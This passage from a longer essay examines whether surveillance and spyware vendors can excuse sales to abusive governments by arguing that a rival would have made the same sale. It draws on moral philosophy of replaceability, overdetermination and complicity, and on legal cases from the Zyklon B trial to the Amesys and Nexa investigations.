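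Integrity gives an engineer who has campaigned for press freedom a good reason not to write spyware for a secret police force. It gives her less committed colleague much less reason, as MacAskill (2013) points out about careers generally in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Many people starting work have no deep commitment against the industries that would hire them. Making no difference could then excuse the colleague but not the campaigner, which seems the wrong way round. Integrity also concerns the engineer, whereas a hacked journalist would presumably object to the sale because of what it did to her.

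Williams and Glover also disagree about how much George's choice would influence others. Williams doubts that it would set an example, because George isn't a public figure and other people have probably already made up their minds. If Williams is right, a consequentialist can't avoid the uncomfortable answer by appealing to side effects.

### The supplier who would do less harm

Refusing does not seem to help anyone if the victims fare the same whatever the developer does. Glover quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn as saying that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover replies that people who act on this principle keep their own hands clean, but others probably suffer for it. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel uses the onion to pull her out. When other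 sinners grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

The argument for supplying is even stronger if the developer would do less harm than the rival. MacAskill measures the difference a worker makes by comparing her with whoever would otherwise have the job. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company to give most of her salary to charity. Someone else would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off. If the people harmed by climate change understood this, they would all ask her to accept the job.

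MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and saved 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks that working for an evil organisation is always wrong has to explain why people admire him.

A vendor could use the same reasoning, arguing that it will remove journalists from the target list and cut off a customer who abuses the product, while its rival will do neither. If that is true and the limits work, refusing to sell would expose more people to surveillance, including the journalists the vendor would have removed from the list.

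But Sophie's case differs from most spyware sales. Her pollution affects everyone slightly, so a smaller total leaves nobody worse off, while spyware affects particular people. If one product is better at hacking iPhones and another at hacking Android phones, each might be used to hack 200 people a year, but different people. A journalist whom the police could hack only with this vendor's product is worse off because of the sale, even if the total is unchanged. MacAskill recognises this problem when he discusses a financial trader whose work changes which poor people lose money. He thinks her job can still be justified, provided that she doesn't intend the harm and either causes less of it than her replacement would or does far more good with her earnings. Most vendors keep the money, so they would have to show that they cause less harm than a replacement would.

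MacAskill also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He puts arms industry work in a less serious category, "morally controversial" careers. Writing software for a police force that mostly hunts kidnappers seems to belong there too, but an operator who routinely breaks into dissidents' phones seems closer to the guard.

A scrupulous supplier may also not stay scrupulous. MacAskill warns that people can lose their ideals among colleagues who don't share them. Suppose a rival's product would reach 200 critics of the government a year. The scrupulous vendor's product would reach 150 if the company keeps its limits, but 260 if it drops them under pressure from investors, because it is the better product. If *p* is the chance that the limits last, the expected number is:

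150*p* + 260(1 − *p*)

This is below 200 only if *p* exceeds about 55%. A vendor that can't explain why it would keep its limits in a bad financial year has not shown that it would do less harm.

### Harm that several suppliers do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case like that of the three interchangeable spyware companies, each of which could use the others as its excuse. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit concludes that they harmed him together and that each acted wrongly by taking part.

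According to Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Parfit defines the group as the smallest set of acts such that, if none of them had happened, the victim would have been better off. In the gunmen case, the group is the two shots. The principle is harder to apply to the three companies, because only one made the sale. The other two might have submitted bids, or might only have been willing to sell if asked. If willingness counts, a company is part of the harm under Parfit's principle before it has done anything. If it doesn't count, the group includes only the company that sold, and the victims would have fared no better without that sale.

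Petersson objects that the principle rests on the wrong comparison even in the case of the gunmen. The two shots would not both have happened if just one gunman had held his fire, but the victim would still have died. The pair look harmful only if we compare what they did with neither of them shooting, and it is unclear why we should choose that comparison. Parfit's conclusion that both gunmen acted wrongly is much more plausible than his explanation of why they did.

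Another way to avoid the problem is to drop the idea that harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *What it means for an event to harm*, a 2024 paper in Law and Philosophy, defends a version of the "causal account", on which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off. If the account uses a historical baseline, "worse off" means worse off than before, so spyware that gives a secret police force a journalist's messages could harm her even if a rival's product was ready. But as Thomsen's case of the city cameras showed, a comparison with the past can mislead about what a technology achieves. One might therefore estimate what a tool adds by comparing with what would have happened without it, but decide whether it harmed someone by comparing with how they were before.

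Some philosophers instead ask what people should do together. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that individuals have moral duties concerning harms that result from many uncoordinated acts, including duties to "collectivize". Venkatesh also suspects that the answer for consequentialists is political and collective. He compares pre-emption with the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that paid its workers more would lose orders to a harsher rival. On this view, an engineer who can't stop a product by resigning might still have a duty to help colleagues refuse together or to campaign for export controls. That seems right, but it leaves open whether she may keep working on the product in the meantime.

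### Judging a sale by the facts or by the evidence

The surveillance developer's argument most closely resembles a defence of arms sales that Christensen examines in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* and calls the inconsequence argument. According to this argument, selling weapons to an oppressive government can be permissible because its victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale. After the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said, "They could buy CS gas from the US."

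Christensen distinguishes two forms of the argument. In the retrospective form, the seller says the sale was permissible because it made no difference. In the prospective form, the seller says it was permissible because the evidence beforehand suggested it would make no difference. A seller can use the prospective form years after the sale, as Hammond may have been doing, because the forms differ in what the seller appeals to, not in when the seller speaks.

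Two cases show the weakness of the retrospective form. In the first, Evidence, a seller has good reason to think that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price, but sells them anyway. It later turns out that other suppliers were offering them. The sale in fact made no difference, but it was still wrong given the evidence at the time, because the seller went ahead despite signs that innocent people would suffer as a result.

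In Ignorance, the sale makes no difference and the evidence would have confirmed this, but the official who approved it never checked. The sale passes both tests, yet she still seems to have acted wrongly. Christensen explains this with two presumptions. An official should presume, until she has checked, that a sale will make a difference, because people buy weapons to affect others and normally choose a supplier for some advantage, such as quality or price. She should also presume that an oppressive government will use the weapons against innocent people. Both presumptions seem at least as reasonable for spyware, whose only purpose is to get into other people's devices.

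These cases trouble objective consequentialists more than subjective ones. Objective consequentialists judge an act by what actually happens, so they may have to accept that both sales were permissible, while subjective consequentialists can condemn both because they judge an act by how the person decided.

The prospective form deals with these cases, but it is hard to satisfy because it requires the same forecast about rival suppliers as the replacement version of the developer's argument. A vendor that estimates an 80% chance of a replacement has shown only that its sale probably adds less harm than it first appears to. Christensen also criticises open licences, such as one from July 2015 that let a British firm sell Hong Kong unlimited tear gas and crowd control ammunition. A government that doesn't know how much it has allowed a firm to export can't claim to know that the exports make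 no difference. The same is true of a spyware vendor that sets no limit on the number of targets and keeps no record of them.

### Profiting from the victims' position

Suppose a seller meets all these demands and can show that the sale will change nothing. Christensen considers a variation on Jim's case by the philosopher Victor Tadros. This time the soldier means to kill only one villager. If Jim kills the villager instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts. Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for Jim to kill the villager, and few people would disagree.

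A vendor that sells to a torturer because a rival would do so anyway closely resembles this Jim, but Christensen points out a difference. Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans. An arms company that only wants money foresees the harm but doesn't need it, because it has achieved its aim once the buyer pays. Its plan would still succeed if rebels destroyed the weapons on delivery.

This defence is weaker for spyware, because vendors often depend on what happens after the sale. When a customer pays for a number of simultaneous infections and renews the contract only if satisfied, the vendor's plan depends on the customer using the product. If the customer mostly wants to hack journalists, the vendor's future income depends on that hacking, whereas a vendor whose customer mostly pursues drug traffickers can more honestly say that abuse is not part of its plan.

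Christensen also sketches an objection that doesn't depend on what the seller intends. A funeral director profits from a death by helping the people who are grieving, whereas an arms seller who relies on the inconsequence argument profits by helping to put people at a disadvantage. Part of that disadvantage is that so many suppliers are willing to arm their government. The excuse that others would make the sale anyway is therefore part of the misfortune the seller profits from. Christensen calls this exploitation and thinks the objection has potential, but he sets it aside because he wants a reply that consequentialists could accept.

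The objection explains what is wrong with the jellybeans better than any argument about outcomes. It is weaker against a researcher who publishes a tool for free, since she makes no money from anyone's misfortune, though she may gain a reputation. A vendor might also reply that exploitation usually involves taking advantage of someone in a deal, and that it has no dealings with the journalist, but this defence is weak if customers buy the product because the journalist is vulnerable.

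### The insult in an offer to sell

Christensen himself replies that arms sales can do a kind of harm that the inconsequence argument leaves out. He distinguishes a conditional seller, who sells only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference, from an unconditional seller, who would sell regardless. The unconditional seller clearly gives too little weight to the victims' interests. The conditional seller may not, but the victims can't see a seller's intentions. They see someone handing weapons to the people who beat them, and can reasonably conclude that the seller doesn't care what happens to them.

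Christensen calls the resulting injury an expressed harm. It depends on how the victim reasonably understands an act, even if she is mistaken. In one of his examples, Carol is friends with two people whose employer has suspended them for making homophobic comments to a colleague, Fay. Carol turns down an invitation to Fay's birthday party because she will be on holiday, and Fay takes the refusal as a homophobic snub. Fay suffers an insult even though Carol didn't intend one. Carol can repair the damage by explaining herself and suggesting another day.

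This matters for the no-difference argument because insults can add up even when physical harms don't. If one country sells a regime its tear gas, another country doesn't make that sale, so the physical harm from one sale replaces the harm from the other. The same might be true of an insult in the sale itself. But several countries can offer weapons at once, and every offer is a further insult. Every two years, for example, Britain invites representatives of oppressive governments to an arms fair in London. Christensen argues that if Britain stopped, those governments' victims would suffer one fewer insult, whatever other countries did.

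The reply is clever, but the harm it identifies may be small. Ten offers may not hurt a dissident ten times as much as one. To keep the argument simple, Christensen also assumes that the sale does no good that could outweigh the insult. A vendor whose spyware also helps the police rescue kidnapped children would reject that assumption. Christensen accepts that an expressed harm doesn't settle the matter by itself.

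A conditional seller might be able to remove the insult by proving its good intentions. Christensen suggests that Britain could have given a large share of its tear gas profits to Hong Kong's democracy movement. A spyware vendor could similarly offer its profits to the journalists its customers hack, but it would probably lose those customers.

### A secret sale

Spyware is a severe test for this reply because its makers design it to go unnoticed. Suppose a vendor privately sells spyware to a ministry, and it stays on a dissident's phone for five years. She never finds out, and nobody outside the ministry and the company hears of the sale. A rival would have supplied the same thing. On Christensen's definition, an expressed harm occurs only if the victim experiences it, so none occurs here.

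Christensen anticipates the suggestion that sellers could avoid expressed harm by keeping their deals secret. He answers that there are strong independent reasons for openness in the arms trade, including preventing corruption and making sure that sellers follow the rules. These are good reasons to require vendors to publish their sales, but they don't show that this secret sale harmed the dissident. If the sale really changed nothing else, the inconsequence argument still holds. His view also implies that of two vendors making identical sales, the one that hid its sale better did less harm, which is hard to accept.

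A vendor can't be sure that a sale will stay secret. The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis learned that his phone had carried Predator, and leaks have exposed whole lists of customers. Suppose that 1,000 people are targets and 3% eventually find out. On the prospective form of the argument, the vendor should expect to insult about 30 of them. But if a rival's sale would have been just as likely to leak, the insult in the vendor's sale also replaces one that the rival would have caused. Only the vendor's extra offer to sell adds an insult, and a company that bids and loses insults the victims in that way too, even though the police never use its product.

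A theorist could avoid these results by saying that contempt wrongs people whether or not they know about it. Legal scholars have a related idea, "expressive harm", which on one account does not require a distressed victim. Many people think that the state wrongs a woman when it secretly reads her messages, even if she never finds out. They could reasonably say the same of a company that sold the state the tools without caring what happened to her. This view would cover the secret sale. But Christensen set out to persuade consequentialists who care only about how people's lives go, and they would have no reason to accept it.

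### What different moral theories allow

Consequentialists can accept more of the developer's defence than other moral theorists can. If a sale has no bad effects, including side effects and insults, an objective consequentialist must say it isn't wrong. But very few sales are like this, and even then the consequentialist can still criticise the seller. Christensen compares an unconditional seller to someone who tosses a coin to choose between a good act and a terrible one, and who has taken an outrageous risk with other people's lives even if the coin lands well.

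Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, can reject the excuse outright in the jellybeans case. Yet many of them give some weight to the fact that a harm would have happened anyway. They think Jim may shoot one of the twenty villagers to save the rest, because that villager would have died whatever Jim did, but may not shoot a man from the next village whom the soldiers had no plan to kill. This suggests that making no difference can help to justify an act that rescues other people, but not one that only makes money. Deontologists should therefore take the excuse seriously from a vendor that really does protect people from a worse rival, but not from one that merely wants the contract.

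Virtue ethicists ask what a good person would do and what an act reveals about someone's character. They can accept that a sale changed nothing and still call it greedy or callous, since those words describe the seller. Glover warns against moving too quickly from a judgment of character to a verdict on the act. He would admire a Jim who said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, but thinks this Jim would be deciding wrongly. Conversely, Schindler was an opportunist by many accounts, but few people think he should have closed his factories.

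A developer can test its motives by asking whether it would still sell to abusive customers if every rival left the market. If it sells to them only because someone else would, it should then stop, since they could not get such tools elsewhere. If it would keep selling and raise its prices, the rivals were not its reason for selling.

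## Judging how far the developer takes part in the abuse, in morals and in law

Most people would blame a getaway driver for his part in a robbery even if the gang had a second driver waiting. Wrongfully taking part in a wrong that someone else commits is called complicity. A developer's complicity is harder to judge because the product may have lawful uses, the police decide what to do with it, and a rival may have had the same thing ready.

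### When two products would each have been enough

Suppose a secret police force runs spyware from two vendors, A and B, on one journalist's phone. Each product copies her messages, and the police use the copies to find and arrest her source. Under the but-for test, A's product did not cause the arrest, because B's would have delivered the same messages anyway. The same reasoning applies to B's product, so the test implies that neither caused the arrest, even though the police used them to find the source. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

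The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a better test, which Richard Wright later refined. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Applied to vendor A, it works like this:

1. Pick a set of things that really happened: the police wanted the source, the messages on the phone identified him, and A's product copied them. Leave B's product out.
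2. Check that the set was enough to lead to the arrest. It was.
3. Take A's product out of the set. What remains is not enough, so A's product was a cause.

The same steps, with B's product in place of A's, show that B's product was a cause too.

If only A made the sale, A's product is still a cause, even if B had an identical product ready to deliver that day. B's offer is not a cause, because the set can contain only things that happened, and B's software never copied anything. The developer's argument that someone else would have made the sale therefore fails as a claim about causation. A can still say, perhaps truthfully, that the source would have gone to prison anyway, since the test does not measure whether anyone ended up worse off.

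Small contributions are harder to classify. Suppose an agency must monitor 1,000 phone lines at once to cover a protest movement. Supplier A provides equipment for 600 lines, supplier B for 600 and supplier C for 100. A and B have enough together but not alone, so both are causes. C does not seem to be one, because adding its 100 lines to A's or B's gives only 700, and A and B together don't need them. But if we may count only 300 of B's lines, adding A's 600 and C's 100 makes exactly 1,000, and C becomes a cause too. Wright accepts this kind of splitting in pollution cases. A minor supplier therefore can't rely on the test to rule it out as a cause.

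The test also identifies far too many causes to settle who is complicit. The journalist's phone had to be charged, so the electricity company's supply was a necessary element too, yet nobody would call the company an accomplice.

### Gardner on making a difference through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner nevertheless argues that causation is essential to complicity. He thinks accomplices always make a causal difference, but through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. Someone who hires a hitman causes the victim's death, but the hitman is the killer. Similarly, Gardner defines torture as inflicting pain, which does not include contributing to someone else's infliction of it. If a vendor's spyware leads the police to a dissident and they torture him, the vendor has not tortured him, though it may be an accomplice. If the vendor's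 own staff break into his phone, it is a principal in the hacking, an issue that WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO raised.

Gardner has to explain how an accomplice makes a difference when the principal didn't need the help. One of his examples is a person who lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house without them. English law treats the lender as complicit only if the loan actually assists the burglar, and Gardner agrees. If the burglar leaves the tools in his van, the lender has tried to help and failed, but if he uses them, the lender has contributed to the burglary, even though there would have been a burglary anyway. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose spyware a ministry never installs is not complicit in the ministry's hacking, though offering it may still have been wrong.

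Gardner also discusses the arms dealer who says that somebody else will sell the weapons if he doesn't. The dealer thinks the wrong of his own deals is cancelled out by the deals he keeps his competitors from making. Gardner disagrees, because the dealer is responsible for his own deals in a way that he isn't for theirs. Preventing their deals can justify his own only if that was why he sold the arms, so a dealer who did it for the money can't use this justification.

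On Gardner's view, therefore, a replaceable developer must justify taking part, and being replaceable might be a justification. A vendor can at least make that argument if its board minutes record that it took a contract to keep out a rival whose product would have monitored more people. It can't if its lawyers discover the rival's bid five years later, because the bid played no part in its decision.

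Critics could say that Gardner finds a difference only by counting in an unusual way. Suppose the police will hack a journalist with vendor A's product if A sells it to them, and with vendor B's if A refuses. Gardner treats these as two different wrongs, only one of which A contributes to, but the journalist would notice no difference. A is supposed to care which one happens because one of them would be A's own. That sounds close to Solzhenitsyn's resolve that the lie should not come into the world through him, which Gardner set out to improve on. Gardner would probably reply that being responsible simply involves having a special relationship to one's own acts. That explains why A has to account for the sale, but not why the journalist should care which vendor made it.

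He also admits a difficulty with the word "complicit". It could apply to anyone who contributes to a wrong, even with good justification, or only to those whose justification fails. An outsider who calls a company complicit should say which sense they mean, since a company that is complicit in the first sense may have done nothing wrong.

### Kutz on joining in

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), defends the opposing view that people can be accountable for what a group does without having made any difference to it. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that one crew more or less hardly affected the destruction. Kutz argues that each airman is accountable because he knowingly joined in and meant to do his part. Gardner thinks Kutz gives up on causation too quickly.

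If Kutz is right, being replaceable does not affect a developer's accountability. An engineer who writes part of a system that she knows is meant to find members of a banned religion is accountable for the searches, even if a colleague could easily have written the same code. Gardner would probably agree about her, but not about an engineer whose team threw away her code before delivery. That engineer's code helped no one, so for Gardner she only attempted to be an accomplice. Kutz can still count her as a participant in the project.

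But Kutz's view gives a developer a different defence, that it never joined in the abuse. A company that sells the police the same router it sells to hospitals can say it knew some officers might misuse the router but never meant to play a part in that. This defence is much weaker for a company that wrote special features for the police, trained their officers and attended their planning meetings. For Gardner, even the ordinary router could contribute to the abuse if the police used it, so neither philosopher is stricter than the other with every developer.

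### Scoring two developers

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's theory of complicity has room for both ideas. They developed it in 2013 to help with dilemmas such as that of an aid agency whose food imports partly end up with a warlord. *Digital complicity* (2018) applies their theory to technology and prints their formula for complicit blameworthiness (CB):

CB = (RF\*BF\*CF) + (RF\*SP)

- BF is the badness of the principal's wrong.
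- RF is the contributor's responsibility for the contributing act, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and on what they knew, or should have known, about the wrong and their contribution to it.
- CF is the size of the contribution. It is greater if the contribution was essential, close to the harm in the chain of events, or irreversible.
- SP is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

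Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and the scores in this example are invented. Developer A sells a police force general network equipment that it also sells to banks. Developer A has read about political arrests in the country but hasn't asked what the equipment is for. Developer B builds the same force a filter that recognises the online habits of a persecuted religious group.

| | A: general equipment | B: custom filter |
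|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (BF) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.5 |
| RF\*BF\*CF | 0.054 | 0.567 |
| RF\*SP | 0 | 0.45 |
| Blameworthiness (CB) | about 0.05 | about 1.02 |

B scores about 19 times as high as A, although the police use both products against the same people. A's score depends heavily on what A knows. If a newspaper reports that the police use A's equipment to find believers, and A renews the contract anyway, its responsibility might rise to 0.9, which would triple its blameworthiness.

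The counterfactual argument affects only the contribution factor. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in only some of the ways events might unfold. Their example of the latter is a back-up assassin, whom the plot needs only if the first one misses. A vendor that a rival would probably, but not certainly, have replaced is in a similar position. If B could show that it had such a rival, convincingly enough to reduce its contribution from 0.7 to 0.2, its score would fall by 40%, to about 0.61. Most of the remaining score comes from shared purpose, which doesn't depend on whether a rival was waiting.

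Oddly, the formula counts badness only in its first term, so a company that fully shares an official's wish to spy on parking offenders gets the same second term as one that fully shares a wish to torture, unless the person scoring adjusts for this. The formula would also still give B a score of 0.45 if its filter never reached the police and its contribution was therefore zero. Lepora and Goodin would not call B complicit in that case, because they require a contribution that could causally help the wrong. The scores are most useful for finding out which factor a disagreement is about. They can't be used to compare the developer with the police, since the formula covers only contributors. *Digital complicity* classes consultants who customise and install a database so that a regime can track innocent people as co-principals, who jointly commit the wrong, and Developer B might be one too.

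The paper also treats the excuse "if not us, someone else" as a claim to have chosen the lesser evil. It describes the excuse as distasteful from people who profit so obviously from winning, and points out that a company usually has options between growing by any means and failing. In this framework, a lesser evil is still an evil, even when someone is right to choose it. For example, an aid agency that feeds a warlord's soldiers in order to feed starving children should still admit that it fed the soldiers.

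### Zyklon B and the suppliers who knew

Courts have had to define complicity more precisely than philosophers, because a judge must convict or acquit. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a gas for killing lice and other vermin. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. The court's legal adviser had told it to be sure that Allied nationals had died from the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew the SS would use it to kill people.

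He did not ask the court to decide whether the SS could have managed without the firm. It very likely could have, since another company distributed Zyklon B in western Germany and the SS also murdered people with guns and engine exhaust. The arguments that another supplier would have replaced the firm and that the SS already had other means of killing both had some basis in fact, but neither would have been a defence.

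The third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, was a gassing technician. The adviser said that knowledge could not make him guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries, and the court acquitted him. This defence is narrower than the excuse that someone else would do it, because Tesch could have stopped his own firm's deliveries, whatever his competitors then did, but Drosihn perhaps could not. An engineer at a spyware company who has no say over sales could make Drosihn's argument, but her chief executive could not.

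Other judges after the war acquitted people who sold the gas without knowing its purpose, according to the Ninth Circuit's survey of this case law in the Cisco case. The Supreme Court has since ended that case, but the survey remains a useful guide to how international tribunals judge suppliers.

Tribunals disagreed about more general help. One acquitted the banker Karl Rasche because, on the Ninth Circuit's reading, his actions were not enough to count as aiding the crimes. Another convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick of giving money to a criminal organisation, and said it seemed immaterial whether the money was spent on salaries or lethal gas. A seller of general network equipment would want a court to follow the Rasche decision.

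### Charles Taylor and the satellite phones

Under the modern rule, the physical part of aiding and abetting requires help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, supported armed groups that committed atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone, with help that included weapons, fighters, radio operators and satellite phones. The appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction in September 2013.

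The judges in Taylor's case accepted that satellite phones are "perfectly innocuous items", but held that an act's "effect in fact" matters, not what kind of act it is in the abstract. The phones and radios had improved the groups' ability to plan and order operations in which they committed crimes. The help didn't have to serve only criminal ends. Taylor provided a guesthouse that the groups used both for matters connected with peace talks and for moving arms and money. A surveillance vendor therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its customer also uses the tools to catch kidnappers.

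Judges can count a supplier's contributions together, so a vendor can't break its work into a licence, an update and a training course and argue that each was trivial. They decide each case on its facts and can consider the counterfactual argument when they do. The Ninth Circuit, comparing Taylor's case with Cisco's, noted that an embargo on other supplies made Taylor's help count for more. By the same logic, help might count for less where the customer had plenty of alternatives, though it could still be substantial if the customer relied on it.

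Two cases about people who helped killers find their victims are more relevant to surveillance developers. Waldemar Klingelhoefer gave his organisation lists of Communist officials during the Second World War, and a Nuremberg tribunal found him an accessory to their murders. Emmanuel Rukundo, a Rwandan army chaplain, pointed out Tutsi refugees to soldiers on at least four occasions in 1994, and the soldiers took them away and killed them. Rwandan identity cards stated the holder's ethnic group, so the soldiers could probably have identified many refugees without Rukundo. The tribunal that tried him still found that he had substantially assisted the killings.

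A developer usually supplies a method without naming anyone, and the police apply it to people the developer has never heard of. In Cisco's case, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged the difference between supplying a method and naming targets but thought it did not matter, given the allegation that the technology was essential to finding Falun Gong members. The difference might matter more where the tool narrows a search from a million people to 10,000 and officers do the rest by hand.

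### The rejected "specific direction" test

For a short time, suppliers had a better defence. In February 2013, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had sent support to Bosnian Serb forces. They held that help must be "specifically directed" towards the crimes. Under this test, a vendor that equipped an ordinary police force would have had a good chance of acquittal even if some officers used the equipment for torture.

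The judges in Taylor's appeal rejected the test seven months after the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it in Perišić's case. The tribunal "unequivocally" rejected it in January 2014 and confirmed the rejection in 2015. Cisco still relied on Perišić's case, but the Ninth Circuit refused to follow it.

Even this test would not have made replaceability a defence. A company that wrote a filter to pick out Falun Gong members would have directed its help against them, even if many competitors had wanted the contract. The test mainly protected suppliers of general-purpose goods.

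### Knowing about the crime or wanting it

Lawyers still disagree about what a supplier must know or intend to be liable for aiding and abetting a crime. Most international tribunals have required the supplier to know that its acts will help someone commit a crime, or to be aware of a substantial likelihood that they will. It doesn't have to know exactly which crime. Two American appeals courts, the Second and Fourth Circuits, have instead required the supplier to act with the purpose of facilitating the crime. They relied largely on the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the Rome Statute, which uses the word "purpose".

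Whether the law requires knowledge or purpose can decide the case of a developer who only wants the money. A vendor might learn from news reports that its customer tortures activists, regret it, and still deliver the next update because a rival would otherwise take over the contract. The vendor meets the knowledge standard because it knows what it is assisting. It may escape liability on a strict reading of the purpose standard because, like the arms company in Christensen's discussion, it foresees the harm but doesn't need it. The claim that someone else would have done it is not itself a defence under either standard, but it can support the vendor's account of its motives, which can lead to an acquittal under the purpose standard.

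Supporters of the purpose standard reasonably point out that American judges in civil cases apply international rules that nations broadly accept. Everyone agrees that helping on purpose is enough for liability, but some dispute that knowledge is enough. The Ninth Circuit replied that the treaty was a political compromise, that under its own terms it should not be used to limit the wider law, and that it never defines "purpose". The word might mean a sole or main aim, or it might also cover awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events, since that is how the treaty defines intent. On this last reading, the purpose and knowledge standards are almost the same.

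French courts have moved towards judging complicity by what a company knew. Lafarge, a cement company, paid armed groups in Syria to keep its factory running. According to the law firm Freshfields, France's highest court held that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it had precise knowledge of what the main offender was doing and understood that its own conduct helped, even if its motives were purely commercial. Precise knowledge could still be hard to prove against a vendor that avoided asking questions.

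### IBM and apartheid identity documents

South African victims of apartheid sued IBM in New York, alleging that it had supplied the government with computers, software, training and technical support. The government stripped millions of black South Africans of their citizenship by assigning them to nominally independent "homelands", and it needed records to do so. The plaintiffs said IBM had developed essential software for producing identity documents.

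In 2009 the trial judge found the allegations about IBM's assistance sufficient for the claim to continue. She noted that the government had generated the necessary records on equipment IBM had allegedly provided. Some courts describe this kind of help as providing the means to commit a crime. That description fits software that produces a racial identity document better than an ordinary computer in the same office.

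IBM might have argued that the South African state had classified people by race on paper for years before it computerised the work. The judge's reasoning did not require the plaintiffs to prove that a paper system would have failed. Their claim that the software was "indispensable" strengthened the case, but they relied mainly on what the government had used. A trial could have tested how much slower the clerks would have been without computers.

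The Second Circuit ended the case against IBM before trial in 2015, holding that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM acted with the purpose of helping South Africa take away people's citizenship. The outcome might have been different under a standard that required only knowledge. Because the case ended over IBM's state of mind, the judges never had to decide what South Africa could have done without IBM.

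### Amesys and Nexa in the French courts

French investigating judges have spent more than a decade on similar questions about surveillance equipment. In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell technology for intercepting and analysing communications to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and a French partner organisation filed a criminal complaint in October 2011, accusing Amesys and its managers of complicity in torture.

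TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* describes the legal proceedings that followed. Prosecutors saw too little reason to investigate, but a judge opened an investigation in May 2012 and an appeal court allowed it to continue. Six Libyan victims joined the case. In March 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services came to light, reportedly showing that the regime had used the technology extensively to track, arrest and torture its opponents. In 2021 the judges placed Amesys, two executives and two employees under formal investigation, which French lawyers often translate as indictment. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld that decision for the company and the executives but reversed it for the employees.

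A second case concerns Egypt. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* says the complainants filed it in November 2017, after the magazine Télérama reported that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders in order to sell to the new Egyptian government. The business had become Nexa Technologies. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker* says the judges indicted four executives across the two cases in June 2021, and that the Egyptian case covered enforced disappearances as well as torture.

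Nexa Technologies (2024) says the appeal court has since dropped the Egyptian charge. The company denies selling Egypt spyware and describes its product as a passive system that recorded which internet addresses connected to which servers, but not content or precise location. It adds that the sale went through French export control and that the customer replaced the system with others around 2019. It says the court relied on all these reasons, though it has an obvious interest in describing the ruling that way.

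Neither investigation has led to a trial. In the Libyan case, the judges refused in 2023 to carry out several inquiries that the defence and the prosecutor had requested, but the appeal court ordered them to carry out some. TRIAL International reported in April 2025 that the judges had since appointed a technical expert. In 2026 the law firm Kingsley Napley still listed the Amesys investigation as ongoing. The judges must close it before deciding whether to send anyone to trial, as FIDH explained when announcing the indictments.

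If the Libyan case reaches trial, the expert's work could matter a lot. A finding that the equipment produced the intercepts in a torture victim's police file would tie Amesys's product to that victim. According to Citizen Lab, a Paris judge dismissed a similar case in December 2020 against Qosmos, a French company accused of supplying surveillance equipment to Syria, because there was not enough evidence of a causal link between the equipment and the torture. The lack of a causal link is a much stronger defence than the claim that another company would have supplied the equipment. If Syria's torturers never used a product, its maker did not assist them, on Gardner's view or under the substantial effect test.

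Nexa's point that its system was replaced in 2019 carries less weight. The replacement is some evidence that Egypt could find another supplier by then, but it doesn't show that one was available when Nexa made the sale. And if officers used Nexa's system to find someone before 2019, the replacement does not undo that.

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove causation by charging a different offence. In 2023 German prosecutors indicted four former FinFisher executives for selling surveillance technology to Turkey without an export licence. That offence is complete once the company exports without a licence, so prosecutors don't have to connect the software to any particular victim, and the executives could not defend themselves by arguing that a licensed competitor would have made the same sale.

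### The UN Guiding Principles

Most vendors will never face a criminal court over what their customers do. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a standard of conduct for all companies. They are not legally binding, though some governments and contracts refer to them. Under the principles, a company can be involved in harm in three ways, each with its own consequences.

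| Involvement | Surveillance example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A company's own staff hack a journalist | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to repair it |
| Contributing to harm | A company builds a filter that the police use to find a persecuted group | Stop or prevent its contribution, use its influence to reduce any harm that remains, and help to repair the damage |
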